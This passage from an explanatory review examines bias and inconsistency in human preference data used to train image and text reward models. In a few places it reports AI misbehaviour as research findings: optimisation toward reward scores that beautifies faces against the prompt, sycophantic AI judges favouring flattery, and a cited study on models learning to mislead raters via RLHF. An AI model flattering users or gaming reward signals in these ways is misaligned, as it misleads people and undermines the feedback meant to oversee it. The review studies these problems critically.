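| Average time per comparison | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |

The differences in reliability between the groups could be due to chance. In both groups, ratings from a single rater were unreliable, but three or four raters were enough for moderate reliability.

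Yet listeners and readers preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Length may explain some of this, since listeners can't skim a reply or see how long it is. Both groups gave longer replies higher scores. The effect was about 40% stronger for readers, though the evidence for that difference is borderline. When explaining their choices, listeners wrote more about the user and about help, while readers wrote more about detail. The preferred reply also differed between the groups about twice as often for prompts that made sense only with the previous message.

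The groups' judgements probably differed less than the 53% figure suggests. Many pairs were close, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only clear wins. The ICC describes scores across all 200 replies, but two replies to the same question may be closer in quality than two picked at random. Nine raters may therefore be less reliable at picking the winner of a pair than 0.81 implies.

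Even so, when developers build voice assistants by converting text comparisons into speech, the choices people made while reading may not hold for listeners. A rule that treats any gap under 30 points as a tie might work for readers but would discard many real choices by listeners. The study's listeners were in the United States and heard replies written for the screen, mostly in one neutral synthetic voice. A more expressive voice brought the listeners' gaps closer to the readers'.

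The readers' average score was within half a point of the average given by the people who had held the original conversations. This is mildly reassuring about hired raters, though the two groups could still have disagreed about individual replies.

### When raters disagree with themselves

Averaging works best when each rater has an opinion to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue, from text-only data, that raters often don't have one. Some people in the PRISM dataset rated an identical exchange more than once. One of them scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 one time and 54 another. The second rater's inconsistency is easier to understand, since the same answer can look balanced or evasive.

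In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were. When the same rater scored two wordings of the same request, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of removing inconsistent raters. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared how much the rater's scores varied within the theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and simulated the small panels that developers often use, with five raters voting on whether each request was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the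 majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests.

The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher. This is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only six or seven points.

It is also unclear how many of the changed verdicts were improvements. Panels drawn only from the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, but panels drawn only from the less consistent ones changed 11, so some changes probably came from having different people judge close cases. The measure also treats a rater who gives 90 to everything about privacy as more consistent than one who gives 20 to a mild request and 90 to a serious one, so removing "inconsistent" raters could remove people who draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering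 produces better reward models.

Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. They can instead check for it by showing raters a few items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project adds about $250 to the cost. Repeating items identifies raters whose answers are close to random, but it misses those who consistently misread the instructions.

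### Who finds a picture harmful?

For the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 generated pictures that people had earlier submitted as unsafe, each shown with its prompt. About 32 people scored each picture twice on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

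Agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was low partly because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pictures that an earlier set of safety raters had disagreed about. Some of the remaining disagreement was between demographic groups. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores a picture as more harmful than a rater from the second group does, so 50% means no difference.

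| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are statistically significant but small, and a rater's gender or ethnicity is a poor predictor of how they will score a particular picture. Some combinations of traits mattered more. Black raters in Generation Z agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for Generation Z as a whole was 1.04. Because overall agreement was low, even the more cohesive group must have disagreed often.

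Small average differences can change the verdict on a borderline picture. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and looked for pictures that one panel usually called unsafe and the other safe. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each usually flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters passed. White panels tended to pass 17 that the others flagged. A developer with five raters per picture would get a different answer on perhaps one picture in twenty in this category, depending on whom it hired.

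The earlier safety raters, who had trained on written guidelines, missed many of the biased pictures that DIVE's raters considered harmful, but fewer of the violent and explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues describe this as a possible blind spot, which seems plausible because people who know a stereotype's history can recognise it more easily. But the researchers took the higher of each DIVE rater's two scores, which makes more pictures count as harmful. They also had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the raters' backgrounds.

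### What training does with a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of raters prefer picture A, a watercolour fox, and 30% prefer picture B, a photographic one. All of them have looked carefully and understood the question. As before, the gap between the pictures' Bradley–Terry scores is about 0.85. A generator trained only to maximise the score will always produce A, because A scores higher, and would do so even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

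The KL penalty softens this, so that the original odds of A over B rise only by a factor of $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If the original generator drew both equally often, the result depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of outputs that are A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

A β of 1 reproduces the raters' split, but that isn't obviously fairer to users. If each user gets one picture, drawn at random in those proportions, the chance that they get the kind they prefer is 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If every user gets A, the chance is 70%. To do better, the developer must offer both pictures or find out which kind each user prefers.

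On factual questions, the minority's judgement may deserve no weight. If 30% of raters think somebody is riding a motorcycle that is actually parked, the developer should train on the majority's answer.

### Stress and attitudes to risk

Training would amplify a shared bias in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could cause such a bias by leading raters to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation.

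In one illustration, raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply. A pair that would have split 50/50 now splits 53/47, and the Bradley–Terry gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would give the favoured reply about 77% of the time. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the problem, because people who work for the same vendor under the same conditions could all shift in the same direction.

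This is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Most of the evidence that such work is stressful comes from content moderators, who spend their days looking at violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether preferences drift during a session or after distressing prompts, but they don't show the effect in any deployed model. Average scores stayed stable over the 20 comparisons in Broukhim and colleagues' study, though those raters saw only innocuous material. The tired students in Shahriari and colleagues' experiment worked less carefully, which is a different problem from a change in their preferences.

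In a four-page workshop paper, *Annotator Risk Preference as a Catalyst for Systemic Bias in Multimodal AI*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) propose that a rater's tolerance for risk also affects how they label ambiguous or socially sensitive material. For example, a cautious rater might mark a borderline picture as harmful, while a bolder one lets it pass. This is again a proposed mechanism to test, not evidence that deployed models have inherited raters' attitudes to risk.

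### Giving some votes more weight

When raters disagree because some are careless, a developer can give more weight to the reliable ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this for text models. The method uses the votes to estimate the likely right answer to each comparison and how often each rater gives it. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

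Comparisons that divide reliable raters also get less weight in training. With five equally reliable raters and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Ordinary DPO on majority votes would weight both comparisons equally.

The method takes little extra work if several people have already rated each pair, but it assumes that every comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this assumption as a statistical device and say they don't mean to force a single correct answer. The method could still do so in the 70/30 example, because raters who always choose photographs would often disagree with the inferred answer. It would then treat them as unreliable and reduce their influence further.

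A developer can instead recruit a balanced panel, as Rastogi and colleagues did. They paid 637 participants $22.50 each, more than $14,000 in total. This was about $14 per picture, far more than the $0.30 Sun and colleagues paid for each comparison. A developer with a balanced panel must still decide how to combine its scores, because averaging them can hide a problem that only one group noticed.

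### Reward models for groups and individuals

A separate reward model for each group avoids that averaging. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a trial with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be shown. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, for example, wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, with the braille equipment drawn correctly.

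The researchers generated pictures from the descriptions of these photographs, and one designated leader per community scored about 300 of them from 1 to 5. They then trained a separate vision-language model on each leader's scores. The table shows how well each model's ranking of new pictures matched its leader's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LLaVAScore uses a general vision-language model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt.

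| Community | Its own model | HPSv2 | LLaVAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with vision impairments, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Little people, United States | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

HPSv2, trained on contractors who prioritised how pictures looked, was nearly useless here. The communities' own models did better, though their lead over LLaVAScore wasn't statistically significant. As filters, they let through 20% to 50% of the pictures the leaders considered poor and rejected 10% to 31% of the good ones. An untrained version of the same model let through at least 95% of the poor ones.

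This approach relies heavily on one person's judgement. The leader consulted members before scoring, but the reward model learns how that one person applied the group's wishes. When one leader scored some pictures again, the agreement between the two sets of scores was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect. To spare the leaders distress, the researchers also removed pictures with deformed bodies before scoring, so the models may be unreliable on such pictures.

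A developer can go further and fit a reward model to each user. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, train a shared evaluator that scores every picture on 50 visual dimensions, then find the weights that best explain a user's past choices:

$$r_u = \lambda_u \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the list of 50 scores for a picture and $\lambda_u$ is the user's list of 50 weights. The reward $r_u$ is the sum of each score times its weight.

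In an example with only two dimensions, brushwork and fine detail, the watercolour fox scores 2 points higher than the photograph on brushwork and 1 point lower on detail. For a user who weights brushwork at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, the watercolour leads by 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose it 80% of the time. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 0.4, the watercolour trails by 1.4, and the formula predicts that they will choose it 20% of the time.

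Bai and colleagues tested this on people from Pick-a-Pic. For users with 31 to 60 past choices to learn from, personal weights predicted 77% of new choices correctly, compared with 69% for one set of weights shared by everybody. Users with few choices start near the population's average weights, and a penalty keeps their weights from moving far without evidence. To generate a picture, the system repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the picture's score for that user, without changing the generator. The resulting pictures won 63% of comparisons with ordinary ones, but the search adds computation to every request.

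The gain is smaller for people who weren't in the training data. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of pictures from two recent generators, with 15 people scoring each picture. Their reward model used a few of a new person's ratings, their demographic details and their similarity to earlier raters to predict which of two pictures they would prefer. It was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which has no information about the person. Part of that two-point lead may come from training the model on the same kinds of pictures as those in the test.

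*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that needs no training for each user. It infers which criteria to apply to new pictures from written explanations of why the user probably preferred certain earlier ones.

These personalisation methods all assume that a user's past choices reflect a stable taste. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before personalising. If someone would choose differently on another day, a reward model fitted to a few dozen of their clicks may learn what happened to appeal to them that day.

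## Which images do raters favour for the wrong reasons?

A developer might ask a rater which of two generated portraits is better made. One shows a handsome man with misshapen irises. The other shows a plain man, and the image has no visible faults. If the rater picks the first portrait because the man is handsome, the developer records a preference for the one that is less well made.

Voting for a picture because it looks good isn't always a mistake. Pick-a-Pic's users clicked the picture they preferred, and good looks are a fair reason to prefer one. But developers go wrong when they treat these votes as evidence of image quality, or of how well a picture matches its prompt.

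A good-looking face can produce a halo effect, as an attractive picture may. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 faces with and without a beauty filter, and nobody saw both versions of the same face. The filter typically raised a face's attractiveness by one point on a seven-point scale, and people also rated the filtered faces as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. Mannering and colleagues tested whether the halo effect extends to how people judge the picture's quality, then looked for the same bias in leaderboards, reward models and generated faces.

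### Ranking faces that people believed were generated

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in every set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits, but participants believed that AI had generated all four. Some participants ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality, and the others by their own aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

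The photographs matter most, because a generator's errors can't explain why someone ranked one photograph above another. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues calculated how much more attractive the person found the higher-ranked photograph than the lower-ranked one, averaged over all 20 sets. People tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both instructions (p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference and 0.0018 for fidelity). Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference weakened this bias (p = 0.028) but didn't remove it.

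These p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect. The evidence that wording matters is the weakest of the three, because it comes from comparing two groups of perhaps two dozen people each.

A more serious problem is that the same people ranked the images and then rated the faces for attractiveness. Someone who has just ranked a face first may call it attractive to be consistent, which would produce the same pattern. Attractiveness ratings from a separate group would have avoided this. Photographs also differ in quality. None in the study carried CelebA-HQ's "blurry" label, but flattering light can make both the face and the photograph look better.

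Even if the bias is real, raters asked to judge fidelity may have been following their instructions. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues showed 145 people 109 photographs of real faces and told them that about half were AI-generated. People more often believed a face was real if they had found it attractive, though the effect depended on gender. If attractive faces look more real, a rater who ranks them first for fidelity may be trying to judge fidelity but misjudging it, and clearer instructions would do little to correct that.

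### What the bias could do to a leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate an Elo leaderboard. They set the less attractive photographs (average attractiveness 34) against the more attractive generated faces (average 68). Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive (64 to 54), they led by only 12 points.

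The difference in attractiveness was much smaller in the second contest, which may explain much of the narrower lead. But among participants who ranked by fidelity, the generated faces still finished about three points ahead, even though people found the photographs more attractive. Mannering and colleagues assume that photographs are generally better images than generated faces, but their participants may have disagreed.

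No real leaderboard compares plain photographs with pretty generated faces, and many prompts don't ask for a face at all, so the 124 points don't measure any distortion in Arena's ranking. But even a small bias could change the order near the top. Suppose a tenth of all votes concern faces, and one of two otherwise equal generators wins 67% of those votes by drawing better-looking people. It would win 51.7% of comparisons overall and lead by about 12 points, three times the gap between the top two in Arena's art category.

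### Reward models and the pictures they produce

To look for the bias in reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness. Reward models including MPS, which was also trained on human choices, scored the 16,000 edited pictures with the neutral prompt "a photo of a face". The researchers then checked which edits went with higher scores.

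| Reward model | Correlation between score and attractiveness | Strongest correlate |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness, level with a pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Several of these reward models started from the network CLIP, for which attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates, so the bias probably came from training on people's choices. ImageReward's lower figure is consistent with the wording experiment, though its dataset also differs from the others in ways besides its instructions.

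An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change other things, such as how smooth or sharp the picture looks. On unedited photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score was 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. More detailed prompts also tended to weaken the correlation. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each edited picture, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward and usually shrank for the other scoring models.

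Even a modest correlation can matter once a system searches for high scores. Mannering and colleagues gave image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, a method that repeatedly adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a reward model's score. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, the average predicted attractiveness of the faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 scores a picture together with its prompt, so it should have favoured unattractive faces, but its scores rose as the pictures moved away from what the prompt described.

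The search also changed the apparent gender and age of faces. In a smaller test with 300 PixArt-α faces, an automatic classifier judged that 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

The attractiveness figures also come from an automatic predictor, which Mannering and colleagues trained on people's labels for photographs. Such predictors are rough. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, 2026) used three, two of them trained on the same face collections as this one, and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61 with people's ratings. A rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is probably too large to be measurement error, but I would not rely on small differences.

 

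Human ratings in the same audit suggest that the problem also occurs in ordinary use. Alvero and colleagues gave generators simple prompts that never mentioned looks, such as asking for a picture of a Korean female lawyer. They had 550 American adults rate some of the faces, mixed with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The audit can't show whether preference training is the cause, since developers also change the training pictures, the filters and the network design.

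Flattering faces may also affect how people judge real ones. In a hiring experiment with 570 people, Alvero and colleagues showed some participants job applications with generated faces. These participants then advanced 72.5% of real candidates to interview, while participants who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4%. The researchers had picked generated faces that people found very attractive, so typical generated faces may have less effect.

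### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. If $S$ is a picture's original score and $A$ its predicted attractiveness, the adjusted score is:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

The developer chooses the constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

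$$L = \lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose $\beta_0$ is −2 and $\beta_1$ is 0. A portrait with a score of 10 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 8.2. A portrait with a score of 9 and an attractiveness of 0.4 also drops to 8.2, so the two portraits tie.

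The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all combinations of four reward models and five generators, the correlation started between 0.07 and 0.35 and ended between −0.01 and 0.11.

This correction takes little compute and does what the formula is designed to do, but the adjusted scores may not be better. If a generator's more attractive faces also have fewer distortions, the correction will remove some of the credit they deserve for being well drawn. The test covers only the scores of finished pictures, so it doesn't show that a generator trained on adjusted scores would stop beautifying faces. A developer would also have to switch the correction off for prompts that ask for a beautiful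 or plain face.

Changing how people give feedback would tackle the bias earlier. Mannering and colleagues suggest asking raters about fidelity and also having them score several qualities separately. Participants who took longer tended to show less bias, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

### Gender and race in reward scores

Instructing raters to judge fidelity doesn't protect a reward model from other biases. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO in *Bias at the End of the Score*, but looked at how it changed the gender, race and clothing of the people pictured. With ImageReward, the reward model least affected by attractiveness in Mannering and colleagues' tests, 76% of pictures of non-White people became pictures that a classifier labelled White. The figure was 89% for HPSv2 and 36% for CLIP.

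Each picture started from noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". Such noise is hard to find, so any disturbance might push the generator back towards its usual White doctor. To test this, Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, lowering the reward models' score instead of raising it. Non-White people then mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the reward models contributed to the shift towards White people.

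Searching for pictures with higher PickScore scores raised the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. Some of the women ended up unclothed, although the prompts described ordinary scenes such as a person holding a phone.

### From image choices to video generators

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnicity from people's choices to reward models and then to videos. They built their tests around 42 everyday verbs, such as bake, read and climb.

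The first stage used pairs from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. HPD v2's raters preferred the pictures of men for 18 of the 26 verbs with enough pairs, while Pick-a-Pic's users preferred the pictures of women for 11 of 18. Neither count is strong evidence by itself, because if raters had no overall preference, a split at least as uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPD v2 and about half the time for Pick-a-Pic.

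At the second stage, Cai and colleagues generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and scored them against prompts that did not mention gender. HPSv2.0, trained on HPD v2, scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. PickScore scored women 0.12 higher, and HPSv2.1, whose training data are unpublished, scored them 0.10 higher. CLIP already scored women 0.07 higher, so PickScore's training on people's choices had changed little.

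In the third stage, the researchers trained copies of one video generator on each reward model, then prompted the copies with sentences such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos, and their gender labels agreed closely with those of human checkers.

| Reward used in training | Score advantage for men, in standard deviations | Share of videos showing a man |
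|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |

Training shifted the videos toward each reward model's preference, but the size of the shift was not proportional to the strength of the preference. HPSv2.0 favoured men, but the generator already showed them 90% of the time, so their share could rise only a little. Two reward models that slightly favoured women produced large shifts. Preference training can therefore reduce a bias as well as strengthen it.

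The choice of reward model doesn't determine the outcome, though. T2V-Turbo, an existing generator whose developers combined HPSv2.1 with two other rewards, showed men in 92% of its videos, compared with 88% for the model it was built on.

A further experiment by Cai and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that preference data can cause these shifts. They built two artificial datasets of 2.94 million pairs each, one in which the man always won and one in which the woman always won, and added some ordinary pairs from HPD v2. Training the generator on a reward model from the first dataset raised the share of men in its videos to 98%, while training it on one from the second lowered the share to 65%. Men were still the majority in the second case because the generator had produced such a high share of men before this training.

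Cai and colleagues suggest that deliberately biasing the reward in the opposite direction might correct the original imbalance, which a neutral reward would leave in place. They add that developers should consult the people affected about the right balance, since this is not a technical question.

The findings on ethnicity are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report each group's share as a deviation from an equal share, and conclude that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White people. But the listed deviations add up to zero across only the groups that appeared in the videos, so the equal share seems to have changed from model to model. Adding the equal share back gives White people about 89% of the videos before training, 87% after HPSv2.0, 88% after PickScore and 93% after HPSv2.1. On that reading, HPSv2.0 and PickScore reduced the imbalance only slightly, and HPSv2.1 made it worse.

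Training also made people's appearance steadier within each video. The labelled ethnicity stayed the same across all sampled frames in 57% of videos before training and in 83% after training on HPSv2.1. This improves quality, but it also makes a stereotyped video less likely to contain a flicker that would make a viewer doubt it.

Cai and colleagues trained small, older video generators using a single method and reward models that judge still frames. Current systems may respond differently.

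### Should there be one standard of beauty?

A developer could remove every demographic bias and still train a generator towards one kind of picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They accept that an average preference exists as a statistic, but argue that it shouldn't override what a particular user asks for. Someone may want a blurred, badly lit or frightening picture for satire, for a story about grief, or because they like it.

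Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models allow for such requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as clashing colours or poor lighting. Image generators produced one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version, and the reward models scored both against the rewritten prompt. To determine which picture fitted that prompt better, the researchers used a large vision-language model whose judgements agreed well with people's.

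| Model | How often it scored the better-fitting picture higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP both score how well an image matches a text, and neither was trained on human preferences. Their success shows that even fairly simple networks can recognise what these prompts ask for. HPSv3 did worse than chance, so a generator trained on it would often get higher scores by ignoring the prompt.

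Emotions showed the same pattern. When the prompt was for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version of a picture higher than the happy version only 19% of the time. DanceFlux, a version of the generator FLUX trained partly on HPSv2.1, drew more recognisable happy faces than the original FLUX but less recognisable angry, sad and fearful ones.

Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 paintings. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth among the twelve entries on HPSv3's leaderboard, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. These scores are weak evidence because scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Their test with 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise imperfect photographs is sounder, because HPSv3 scored each photograph and a clean generated picture against the same prompt. Although the prompt asked for the imperfection, the clean picture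 scored 5.9 points higher on average.

One could object that most users want polished images. A company has to choose some default, and people preferred the trained generators in most of the comparisons described earlier. Many of the qualities in the rewritten prompts would also be faults if a user got them without asking. Guo and colleagues reply that they accept a polished default but want the generator to depart from it when the user asks. They point out that Google's Nano Banana can already produce both polished and deliberately ugly pictures.

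Their results support this narrower claim better than the broad one in their title. FLUX Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste instead of an average, followed the unusual prompts better than the other FLUX models. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore drew more conventional pictures, but it didn't fail the unusual prompts significantly more often than the original. Some preference training therefore does little harm, and the damage depends on which preferences a developer chooses and how heavily it trains on them.

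Guo and colleagues also claim that polished generators push users to adopt the majority's taste. They do not report measuring users' tastes before and after using them, so this remains a conjecture. A language model wrote the test prompts, so it is also unclear how many people ask for deliberately ugly pictures.

The average may also represent some people's taste more than others'. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) concludes that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used network that scores pictures for beauty, reflects "imperial, realist, and male" taste. If that is right, a polished default may reflect other people's taste even when the user is happy with it.

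## Which answers do raters favour for the wrong reasons?

Raters can also favour a written answer for its appearance. They see at once that it is long, neatly laid out and confident, but have to check the picture again to find out whether it is true.

Two captions describe the photograph of the parked motorcycle. The first reads, "A black motorcycle is parked at the side of a road." The second reads, "A black motorcycle with a chrome exhaust stands at the side of a quiet road, its front wheel turned to the left and a helmet resting on the seat." Everything in both captions is true except the helmet.

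The longer caption has six details to check: the colour, exhaust, position, road, wheel and helmet. A hurried rater who checks two of them at random will miss the false one two times in three. If such raters reject the caption whenever they spot the error, and otherwise pick it 80% of the time because it is more informative, they will pick it in 53% of comparisons (2/3 × 0.8).

Raters make a mistake when they give credit for details without checking them, though valuing detail is reasonable because a longer caption is usually more useful if it is true. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, both readers and listeners favoured longer replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose.

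### Five features, tested one at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so counting how often raters choose them doesn't show whether raters favour length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated length from information in a study of text-only models, which also tested list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Because both had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting were less likely to decide the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote served as the human preference.

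On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Raters' preference for lists isn't necessarily a mistake, because a list can be easier to read.

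For sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time. Although the reward models chose it only slightly less often, they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these habits in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. Raters had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. People chose the jargon answer less often than that in the controlled pairs. One explanation is that knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms, so the reward models learned to reward the terms instead of the knowledge.

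Raters are therefore only partly to blame. Across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the controlled pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The human figures are rough because each pair received only three votes, and all the questions were single messages in English. No one in the study had to check an answer against a picture, a task that would probably make surface features more tempting.

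### When the winners share a style

A reward model can also learn a shortcut from preference data for vision-language models. In MM-RLHF, answers from the stronger models tended to win. If the strongest model often opens with a one-line summary, a reward model can learn to reward opening summaries, even if the raters judged every answer correctly.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, tried to remove this style bias by having the same model write all the candidate answers to a question, so that the preferred and rejected answers would be similar in style. The model could differ between questions. When all the candidates were good, the same model answered again from a degraded copy of the picture, which produced worse answers in a similar style. GPT-5.2 scored the answers with access to the correct one.

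They trained one reward model on 50,000 of these pairs and another on 50,000 from MM-RLHF. The table shows how often each picked the right answer on three tests.

| Test | Trained on MM-RLHF | Trained on the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 51.2% | 75.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 94.7% | 77.1% |

The MM-RLHF version did very well on the test from the same project but little better than chance on VL-RewardBench. Learning the style of particular models would explain this gap, but it could also have learned the standards of MM-RLHF's raters, and the two datasets differ in their questions and scoring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested several later steps of their method separately, but not the use of a single model for each question.

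Corrections like those in RLHF-V also keep the style constant, but editing can leave traces. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that when developers make the losing answer by inserting errors, a reward model may learn to recognise the edits.

### How strongly raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is harder to count than list formatting, because agreeing with a user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three collections of human preferences about text, using an AI judge to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The judge's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test answers.

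In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to its text-comparison site, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
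|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

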